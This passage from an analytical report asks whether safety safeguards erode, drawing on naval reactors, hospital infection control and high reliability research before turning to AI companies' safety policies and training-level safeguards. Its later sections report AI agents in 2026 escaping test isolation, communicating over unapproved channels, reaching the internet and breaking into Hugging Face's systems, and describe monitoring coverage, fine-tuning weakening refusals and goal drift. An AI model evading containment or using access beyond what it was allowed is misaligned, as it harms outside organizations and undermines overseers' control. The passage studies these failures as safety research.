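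Examiners regularly board each ship, run drills, question the crew and inspect the records. A crew that fails may have to stop operating its reactor until it has retrained. In 2007, sailors on the submarine Hampton were found to have skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and invented the results. The Navy removed the captain and disciplined several of the crew. In a longer lapse, the submarine Houston leaked tiny amounts of radioactivity for about two years before the Navy discovered the leak in 2008.

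Both cases resemble the shortcuts in histories of drift, but someone found them before they went as far. Naval Reactors still has small failures, but the record suggests that it has repeatedly stopped them from becoming large ones.

### Infections in Michigan's intensive care units

Hospitals provide better numbers, because infections are common enough to count. Doctors often place a catheter in a large vein near the heart to give drugs to very sick patients, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In 2004 intensive care units across Michigan began a program led by Peter Pronovost, a physician at Johns Hopkins University. It asked staff to do five things:

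- wash their hands
- cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine
- avoid the groin where possible
- remove catheters that a patient no longer needs

The units also used a checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Each unit regularly received its own infection rate. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. In their ten-year follow-up, the mean rate fell from about 2.5 in 2004 to about 0.8 in 2013.

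That is a decline of roughly two-thirds, still in place after a decade, and one of the clearest cases against the idea that improvements inevitably fade. But hospitals elsewhere were improving too. Matching Michigan, an English project, introduced similar measures to groups of hospitals at different times, and infections fell by about as much in units that had not yet started as in those that had. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from wider changes, such as public reporting and widespread attention to infections.

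Whether the infection rate rose again matters more to the question of decay than who deserves credit for its fall. In Michigan it did not rise again, and hospitals kept counting and reporting infections during those years.

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted that upkeep across the United States. Nurses had more patients and less time, hospitals moved infection-prevention staff to other work, and the federal government temporarily made some infection reporting optional. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compares infections with the number it would expect given the type of hospital and unit. By this measure, catheter bloodstream infections changed as follows:

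| Year | Change from the previous year | Level compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +24% | 24% higher |
| 2021 | +7% | 33% higher |
| 2022 | −9% | 21% higher |
| 2023 | −15% | 3% higher |

Years of progress disappeared quickly, and most of it returned within two years once conditions improved, as the renewal form of the conditional claim predicts. But the pandemic was not a clean test of that claim. COVID patients were sicker and kept their catheters longer, so infections would probably have risen even with perfect care. Some safeguards also grew stronger during the pandemic. Infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals, fell by 11% in 2020, perhaps because staff were washing their hands and isolating patients more.

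### What these organizations keep doing

NASA (2002) studied the Navy's submarine program and listed what seemed to make it work. The requirements were clear and achievable, the Navy rarely waived them, and people outside the program's management checked compliance. The space shuttle, by comparison, had more than 3,000 waivers in force.

Similar routines recur in the other cases:

| Routine | Airlines | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors | Michigan units |
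|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authority | Regulators and independent accident investigators | Engineers who set the standards do not manage cost or schedule | Headquarters has its own staff at shipyards | Nurses could stop a procedure |
| Audits | Outside audits of airlines | Checks of each submarine and each organization that works on it | Regular examinations at sea | Regular infection counts |
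| Permission that can lapse | Pilots must pass repeated tests | A submarine must keep its certification | A crew can lose permission to run its reactor | None |
| Training | Simulator sessions | Yearly lessons on the Thresher | Constant drills and examinations | Training in the five steps |
| Reporting | Confidential reports from pilots | Signed records of work and exceptions | Reports go straight to headquarters | Each unit saw its own results |

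SUBSAFE has an unusually strict separation of authority. A program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule but cannot approve an exception when a part doesn't meet a requirement. A designated engineer has to identify the risk and decide, after hearing from the manager and the safety office. A Navy presentation published by the National Academies calls this "separation of powers". The arrangement counters the pressure that Rasmussen described, because the person who would benefit from a shortcut cannot authorize it.

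Certification that can lapse counters a different problem, people forgetting to do things. Anyone who opens a SUBSAFE system for repair has to document the work, test it and sign for it before the system counts as certified again. Some parts also need inspection at fixed intervals. If nobody does an inspection, the Navy loses its basis for letting the submarine dive without restrictions, so neglect causes an immediate and visible problem for people who want to use the submarine.

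Route 4, the helicopter route near Washington, had no such protection. The rules required an annual review, but the route stayed open whether or not anyone did the review. If the chart had expired without a review, somebody at the FAA would have had to look at the route or explain why helicopters could no longer use it.

Training can also remind people why a safeguard exists. Every year, SUBSAFE staff watch a video about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy reminds them that people were dying during the recording. Most of these workers will never see a submarine sink, so their own experience gives them little reason to worry about a missing signature.

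Nobody has shown which of these routines matters most, because the organizations introduced several together. The effect of safety audits in aviation is similarly hard to isolate. In 2025, airlines registered under IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 2.55. The audits may have helped, but airlines with modern fleets and strict regulators are more likely to pass them.

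### High reliability theory

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts, began studying organizations with very good safety records in the 1980s. They worked with the psychologist Karl Weick and spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centers and at electric utilities. Their work became known as high reliability theory, which is often contrasted with Perrow's view that some systems will inevitably have accidents.

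Researchers who studied high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, found that leaders treated safety and performance as equally important, that people learned from small errors, and that one person or device could back up another. Authority also shifted with the situation. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if they see something wrong on the deck. Weick described a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck of the carrier Carl Vinson. Aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land while the crew searched for it, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

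High turnover may even have helped, because sailors leave a carrier so often that the crew is always training newcomers, and experienced people have to keep explaining why they do things. The theory holds that the crew has to produce reliability every day, which makes it close to the renewal form of the conditional claim.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson object, among other things, to Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organization. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. That is a low bar for a busy system. At one fatal accident per 50,000 flights, the world's airlines would now have about two every day. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and they note that landing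 on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

They also argue that the organizations in these studies had easier problems than most. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather. In both cases safety is a large part of the job, and the technology changes slowly. La Porte and a colleague themselves wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

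These are good reasons to doubt that a company working with unfamiliar technology could get the same results by copying an aircraft carrier. They are weaker support for the claim that safety decays in every organization, because that claim is meant to cover simple and stable organizations too. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors also had to stay safe while building new classes of submarine on a schedule, so organizations with conflicting goals can still have a lasting safety record.

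Dulac and colleagues' most useful point is that reliability and safety are different. Employees can perform a task consistently well and make an accident more likely by doing so. Controllers in the Washington tower, for example, kept finding ways to land more airplanes than the airport could comfortably handle, and their success made the arrival rate look sustainable.

### Vaughan among the controllers

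In her work on the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how engineers came to accept deviations. She later studied air traffic control, doing much of her fieldwork at four facilities in New England around 2000. *Dead Reckoning*, published in 2021, describes how controllers learned to catch deviations very early.

Air traffic controllers spend years learning how aircraft normally move. They notice when a pilot turns late, climbs slowly or sounds unsure, and they correct the problem while it is still small. Their separation standard also leaves little room for interpretation. In high-altitude airspace, aircraft usually have to stay five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. When Vaughan did her fieldwork, software in the high-altitude centers automatically reported any breach, and the controller responsible for one could have to stop work and retrain.

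In a 2005 essay, Vaughan compared air traffic control with NASA. Shuttle engineers were working with a new and changing machine, so they had to decide what each piece of damage meant and could talk themselves into accepting it. A controller who sees two aircraft 4.8 miles apart knows immediately that they are closer than the five-mile minimum. Normalization of deviance therefore seems to depend partly on whether a group has a fixed limit that outsiders can check.

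The 2025 collision fits this explanation better than it first appears to. Controllers near Washington relied heavily on visual separation, under which the usual minimum distances no longer apply once a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and promises to avoid it. The helicopter crew twice said they had the jet in sight, and the controller approved visual separation both times. The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard measure of when aircraft were "too close" and recommended creating one.

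Vaughan also portrayed air traffic control as vulnerable to decline, describing staff shortages, aging equipment and tired controllers whose skill made up for other people's decisions. Near Washington, the controllers' ability to spot danger seems to have lasted better than the FAA's willingness to act on what they found.

### How much can a clean record prove?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high reliability theory against the American military's control of nuclear weapons. This looked like an extremely strong case for the theory, because no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found records of many more close calls than the public knew about.

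Several false alarms occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault triggered the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them after learning it was a false alarm. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because someone was running a test tape just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

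Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Extra warning systems had created new sources of error, and secrecy and fear of blame had limited what the military learned. La Porte replied that high reliability researchers had never said that such organizations could not fail. Sagan's cases are a reason not to treat a lack of disasters as proof of good safeguards, but they don't show that the safeguards were decaying, since some of the worst near misses came early and the military later added better locks and controls.

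Statisticians have a quick way to see how little a clean record may prove. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that fits the record at the 95% confidence level makes this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. Applied to the records above, it gives:

| Record | Highest rate that fits | What that would mean |
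|---|---|---|
| 62 years with no certified submarine lost | 4.8% a year | One loss every 21 years |
| 7,000 reactor-years with no reactor accident | 0.043% per reactor-year | One accident every 23 years in a fleet of 100 reactors |
| 81 years with no accidental nuclear detonation | 3.7% a year | One detonation every 27 years |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. For submarines, even the upper limit is much lower than the rate before 1963, when one was lost every three years. For nuclear weapons, a risk of 3.7% a year would be intolerable, and 81 years without a detonation cannot rule it out. The rule also treats the risk as constant, so a recent decline in safeguards could go undetected in any of these records.

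Studying only organizations that succeeded can mislead, as studying only disasters can. Suppose 1,000 identical organizations each have a 5% chance of a serious accident every year. After 50 years, about 77 will have had none, purely through luck. A researcher who visited only those 77 would find dedicated staff and regular drills in many of them, and might conclude that the drills had prevented accidents.

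This objection applies most strongly to aircraft carriers and nuclear command, which researchers chose for their reputations. It is weaker for SUBSAFE, where auditors found decline and recorded the correction, and for Michigan, where the units joined before anyone knew how they would perform. It hardly applies to the long fall in passenger deaths, because that count includes the passengers of airlines that failed.

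## Are safeguards at AI companies eroding?

AI companies are too young to have a fifty-year safety record. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since published revisions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported serious failures during tests of their models. This record covers only about three years, but that is long enough to check whether the companies are following the pattern Vaughan found at NASA.

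### Four conditions for drift

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that companies building the most capable models are likely to drift toward failure even if their staff are careful and follow every procedure. They take four conditions from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and find all four at AI companies:

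- **Production pressure:** companies race one another and the United States races China, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
- **False assurance from success:** when a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, it concludes that both the model and the tests were sound.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach anyone who can act on it.
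- **Weakening independent oversight:** companies write, carry out and enforce the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

The last condition probably does not describe AI companies, because oversight can weaken only if it was once stronger. Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic", and outside scrutiny of the largest companies has recently grown. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors have far less power than a regulator, since OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, but a year earlier they had no such access.

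The choice of cases also limits the argument. All three ended in disaster, so, as Barkett and colleagues accept, they can't show how often these conditions lead to disaster. The cases can be interpreted in other ways, too. Perrow used Three Mile Island to explain how accidents happen without any decay, while Barkett and colleagues emphasize the improvised workarounds that had become routine there.

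### A test for telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence doesn't prove normalization. Safety researchers have resigned, companies have rewritten their policies, and models that pass their tests have still behaved dangerously. They write that all of this would also fit organizations that are "learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

Barkett and colleagues propose that future researchers test whether the companies are learning or normalizing deviance. The researchers would collect every version of the companies' policies, record which way each change went, and compare the dates of the changes with those of other events. Changes should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance. In the second case, the wording should also become more permissive and leave more room to adjust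 to rivals.

One part of the test needs a stricter definition. Under the test, a learning company is expected to qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more protection, but a qualification can also weaken a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would not cross this threshold if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other sources of progress had slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to record this revision as learning or loosening.

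### How the companies changed their rules

The table lists the main revisions before the 2026 incidents, along with a prominent model that a rival had recently released.

| Date and policy | What the company loosened | What it tightened | Its stated reason | Rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three, with fewer fixed methods | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests were rushed, and the science was immature | OpenAI's o1-preview, 33 days earlier |
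| Feb 2025, Google DeepMind, second version | Its own adoption may depend on what other companies do | Recommended security levels, and a plan for deceptive models | Some protections achieve little unless everyone adopts them | DeepSeek's R1, 15 days earlier |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programs | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6 days earlier |
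| Apr 2025, OpenAI, second version | No tracking of persuasion; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model | New reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Simpler thresholds, with other policies covering persuasion | Meta's Llama 4, 10 days earlier |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | No requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Nothing | Few employees could do it, and theft was not the main danger | OpenAI's o3, 28 days earlier |
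| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind, third version | Nothing major | New threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews before large-scale internal use | New research on these risks | OpenAI's GPT-5, 46 days earlier |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a public list of safety goals | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 19 days earlier |

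The companies did not all move in the same direction. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework.

Some changes relaxed rules that a company had not managed to follow. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that models were as far below the danger threshold as the policy required. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It doubled the interval between tests, saying this would avoid rushed work, and replaced the required margin with informal estimates.

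Alaska Airlines also lengthened the intervals between its jackscrew checks for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. Unlike the airline's mechanics and managers, Anthropic announced the whole change at once and explained what it had failed to do. Outsiders could check whether the less frequent tests are better ones by seeing whether they revealed abilities that the earlier tests had missed.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Its reasoning may have been correct, since it was worried about large numbers of people misusing a model, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. But a company can also relax a rule because the rule is about to apply to it, so researchers using Barkett and colleagues' test should record each company's own launch dates as well as its rivals'.

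### The promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest documented case of a company loosening its safety commitments. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to the industry-wide measures.

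Anthropic (2026) gave reasons involving both safety evidence and competition. Its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also thought some of the hardest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the world's best-equipped spies, might be impossible without government help.

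Anthropic also told reporters that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements support the normalization reading more strongly than a coincidence of dates would, although blaming rivals can also be a convenient excuse.

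Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong said that the old text read as an unconditional policy, so making it conditional was a massive change. Both can be right, since Anthropic kept the freedom to weaken its promise and then did so.

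However, the promise Anthropic weakened was about future models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful companies carried on. The loss may still matter a great deal, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company.

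Several later revisions in 2026 added safeguards. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. But it also stopped sharing completely unredacted reports with all regular staff and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

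### Do the revisions follow safety evidence or rivals?

The dates alone aren't enough to answer this, because major releases are so frequent. If a company's rivals together release an average of one important model a month, at random times, there is a 63% chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given date, and an 86% chance in the 60 days before. Every revision in the table followed a rival's release by less than seven weeks, including the one that mostly tightened the rules. A proper test would have to define in advance which releases count, and compare the revision dates with randomly chosen dates.

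The wording is more informative, and it shows what Barkett and colleagues expect from normalization. Between February 2025 and February 2026, all three companies published versions that make some of their protections depend on what rivals do. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. Anthropic's version allows rivals' conduct to either loosen or tighten its protections. The company promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures, and to try to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

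Marais and Leveson recommended tying a safety goal to an outside standard so that managers can't quietly lower it. A rival's behavior is a poor outside standard because the rival is under the same pressure. If each company may weaken its safeguards to match the least careful one, a single lapse can lower the standard for everyone.

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026, by contrast, clearly followed new information about safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: a break-in by its own models, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at or above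 a certain capability level use tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Production pressure was presumably as strong in August as in June, but OpenAI still accepted the delay.

### The failures of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents taking cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them. Without being told to by any human, the agents communicated through an unapproved channel, reached the internet, and in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

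OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the channel and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who responded fixed the problems they knew about and let the tests resume, without understanding what the other team had seen. The attack began on July 10, when the agents started using Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, more than seven weeks after the first sighting. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, though it didn't yet know whose model was responsible.

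This matches Barkett and colleagues' description of structural secrecy almost exactly. It fits normalization less well. NASA's managers repeatedly reviewed the damaged O-rings and declared them acceptable, whereas OpenAI says its leaders did not know how serious the warning was.

Another cause was that OpenAI had never applied many of its product safeguards to these tests. These instructions, filters and monitoring made harmful behavior less likely, but OpenAI left many of them out to find out what the models could do. It later found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That second result probably makes the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI had improved it using what it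 learned from the incident.

Since then, OpenAI has written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

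Anthropic's failures had a simpler cause, a configuration error that left models connected to the internet during hacking exercises. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) summarizes the company's reports on four incidents in which Claude models that had been told they had no internet access reached real outside systems. Anthropic had not found the behavior in its checks before release, and its first search of the test records missed one of the four incidents. In July it called the three it had found closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the targets as simulated.

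That change of mind is evidence of learning. Anthropic's explanation became less reassuring, whereas NASA's explanations of the O-ring damage became more reassuring as the damage continued. In repeated tests, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident.

Precautions also worked in at least one case. In a post about models that work alone for long periods, OpenAI describes unwanted behavior that its usual tests had missed. Because few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring them, the company noticed the problem. It suspended access, then restored it after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards. Safeguards that work usually attract less attention than break-ins, so a list of public incidents will make safeguards seem less effective than they are.

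### Why one episode can't show normalization

Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They found several of the organizational failures that accident researchers describe. Warnings went unheeded, and several layers of protection failed together. All three organizations also ran hacking tests without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, which the institute did deliberately.

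But they conclude that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis". Showing it would require evidence that people repeatedly tolerated the same kind of warning sign, and each organization's record contains only one episode. The O-ring record includes a limit set in advance and a series of decisions to compare with it, which these records lack. AI companies could create a similar record by writing down how a model should behave in a test, then publishing every breach and the decision that followed.

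Lemieux and Abouzeid also warn that the companies largely control what the public knows. In two of OpenAI's cases, for instance, its monitors covered only 20% of the samples. If a company went from that level to monitoring everything, the number of known incidents could rise fivefold even if its models behaved the same. Anyone counting incidents would then mistake better monitoring for a decline in safety.

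### What staff have said

Barkett and colleagues suggest using former employees' accounts as another source of evidence. They name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Leike, who had led its alignment research, complained that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

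These people saw decisions that outsiders could not, and they gave up well-paid jobs when they left, so their accounts deserve weight. But people who resign over safety are not typical of the staff, and all three worked at the same company at about the same time. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than similar complaints from three unconnected companies would be. They also can't tell us whether OpenAI's safeguards have improved or declined since 2024.

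According to Barkett and colleagues, several accounts by former staff describe standards eroding as successive releases caused no visible harm. This is what insiders would see if risks were being normalized. But people who accept a danger stop objecting to it, so the resignations also show that some staff had not accepted it. Engineers also objected the night before the Challenger launch, and managers overruled them. A company's safeguards therefore depend on whether it changes its plans when staff object and on what evidence it requires before going ahead.

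### Weaker rules, missing rules or greater hazards?

The record shows some erosion of safeguards, but mostly in what companies promise. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Neither change visibly contributed to the 2026 incidents.

Those incidents owe more to protections the companies had never put in place than to protections that eroded. OpenAI had not extended its full monitoring to the tests that went wrong, so it had not drifted from an earlier, safer practice. The written policies were also incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at "Critical", its highest level. Less than 16 months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could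 not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and in September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Anthropic had also left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and it restructured its policy before reaching them.

The hazard has meanwhile grown very quickly, which can make an organization less safe even while its safeguards improve. Suppose a company's models attempt 100 dangerous actions a year and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so one succeeds. A few years later, the models are more capable and used far more, and they attempt 1,000 a year. The company has halved its safeguards' failure rate, so they now stop 99.5%, but five attempts succeed each year.

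This is what happened to the Key Bridge, where the protection stayed the same while ships grew. On present evidence, it describes AI companies better than normalization does. Unlike the bridge's owner, though, AI companies create the growing hazard themselves. They also have more control over it, because they can delay a model until the safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did for a time in August.

Repeating the same test on each new model could distinguish a growing hazard from weakening safeguards. As a starting point, the UK institute has reported that agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. If testers ran every new model both with and without its safeguards, a rise in the rate without them would mean the hazard had grown. If the gap between the two rates narrowed, the safeguards would be stopping a smaller share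 of it. About 540 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, and arranging them would be far easier than following hundreds of organizations for a decade.

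## Do the safeguards trained into AI models wear out?

AI companies put some of their safeguards into the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file. They stay the same unless someone changes them, so anyone who loads the file in ten years and gives the model the same text will get essentially the same probabilities for the next word. The weights don't deteriorate the way steel corrodes or people forget emergency procedures they don't practice.

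But the protection can still get worse if somebody trains the model further, which changes its weights. It can also get worse with the weights unchanged, if a conversation runs very long, attackers improve, or the model copies bad behavior from other AI agents.

### Further training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does one job better, such as answering patients' questions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless and nobody intended any damage.

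Later studies have found the same thing in other models and other subjects. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found it in Llama 2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on school mathematics, short-text classification, or computer code. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) found that a model refused 87.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on medical consultations and 57.5% afterwards.

Harmless fine-tuning may override a model's safety training without erasing it. *Unforgotten Safety* instead treats the loss of safeguards as forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites an old one. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal workings before and after harmless fine-tuning. The signal that normally leads to a refusal was still there afterwards, but a stronger signal in favor of complying outweighed it. A few safety examples were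 enough to bring refusals back, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability to recognize a harmful request. Seth and colleagues also recovered much of what their medical model had lost.

Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each pairing of model and dataset. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. Fadli's entropy theory predicts that safety won't recover without corrective training,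 but these models were learning things like arithmetic and school science.

Some of the measured damage was a scoring error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began answering safety questions with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Results also depended on whether the researchers counted refusals or harmful answers. A model that stops refusing and instead gives a careful, harmless explanation scores worse on the first measure but not on the second. Some published estimates of how much fine-tuning weakens safety may therefore be too high, including those from studies that count only refusals, as SafeTune's main score does.

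On this evidence, safeguards weaken when a company changes the model, rather than as the model ages. That makes the weakening easier to manage than the slow decline of a drug plant, because the company knows when it made the change. A company that fine-tunes a model could retest it before relying on it, as the Navy does with its submarines after repairs. Seth and colleagues point out that this company usually has to do the testing, since the original developer may never see the altered version.

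### Long conversations

A chatbot takes the whole conversation so far as its input each time it replies. In a long exchange, that input may include a lot of text that encourages replies its safety training is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

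Such a conversation does not change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts with the safeguards intact, much as a tired food inspector starts fresh the next morning. But this does little to protect a person in crisis who keeps returning to the same conversation.

OpenAI did not say how fast the safeguards weaken or how many messages it takes. It has since estimated that one update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. In later work on risks that only become clear over time, OpenAI gave its models short summaries of safety-relevant context. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are the company's own tests, and they compare versions of the system, so they don't show whether replies late in a long conversation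 are now as safe as early ones.

Researchers have measured a similar effect, called goal drift, in which an agent working through a long series of steps gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested. As the record of past steps grew, the agents became more likely to continue patterns in it.

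Newer models did much better on the same kind of test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while stakeholders and others sent messages urging them to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed only minor fluctuations.

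The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its record. Several continued its drift. In one version of the test, most of the models correctly worked out that they should now pursue profit and invested new money that way, but they failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A model that never drifts on its own may therefore still adopt its predecessor's drift.

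But goal drift does not always make an agent less safe. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which an agent was instructed to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case. The researchers note that an agent that cannot be moved from its goal could be more dangerous if the goal is bad. These tests measure how persistently an agent follows its instructions, which is a safeguard only when the instructions are good.

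### A fixed model in a changing world

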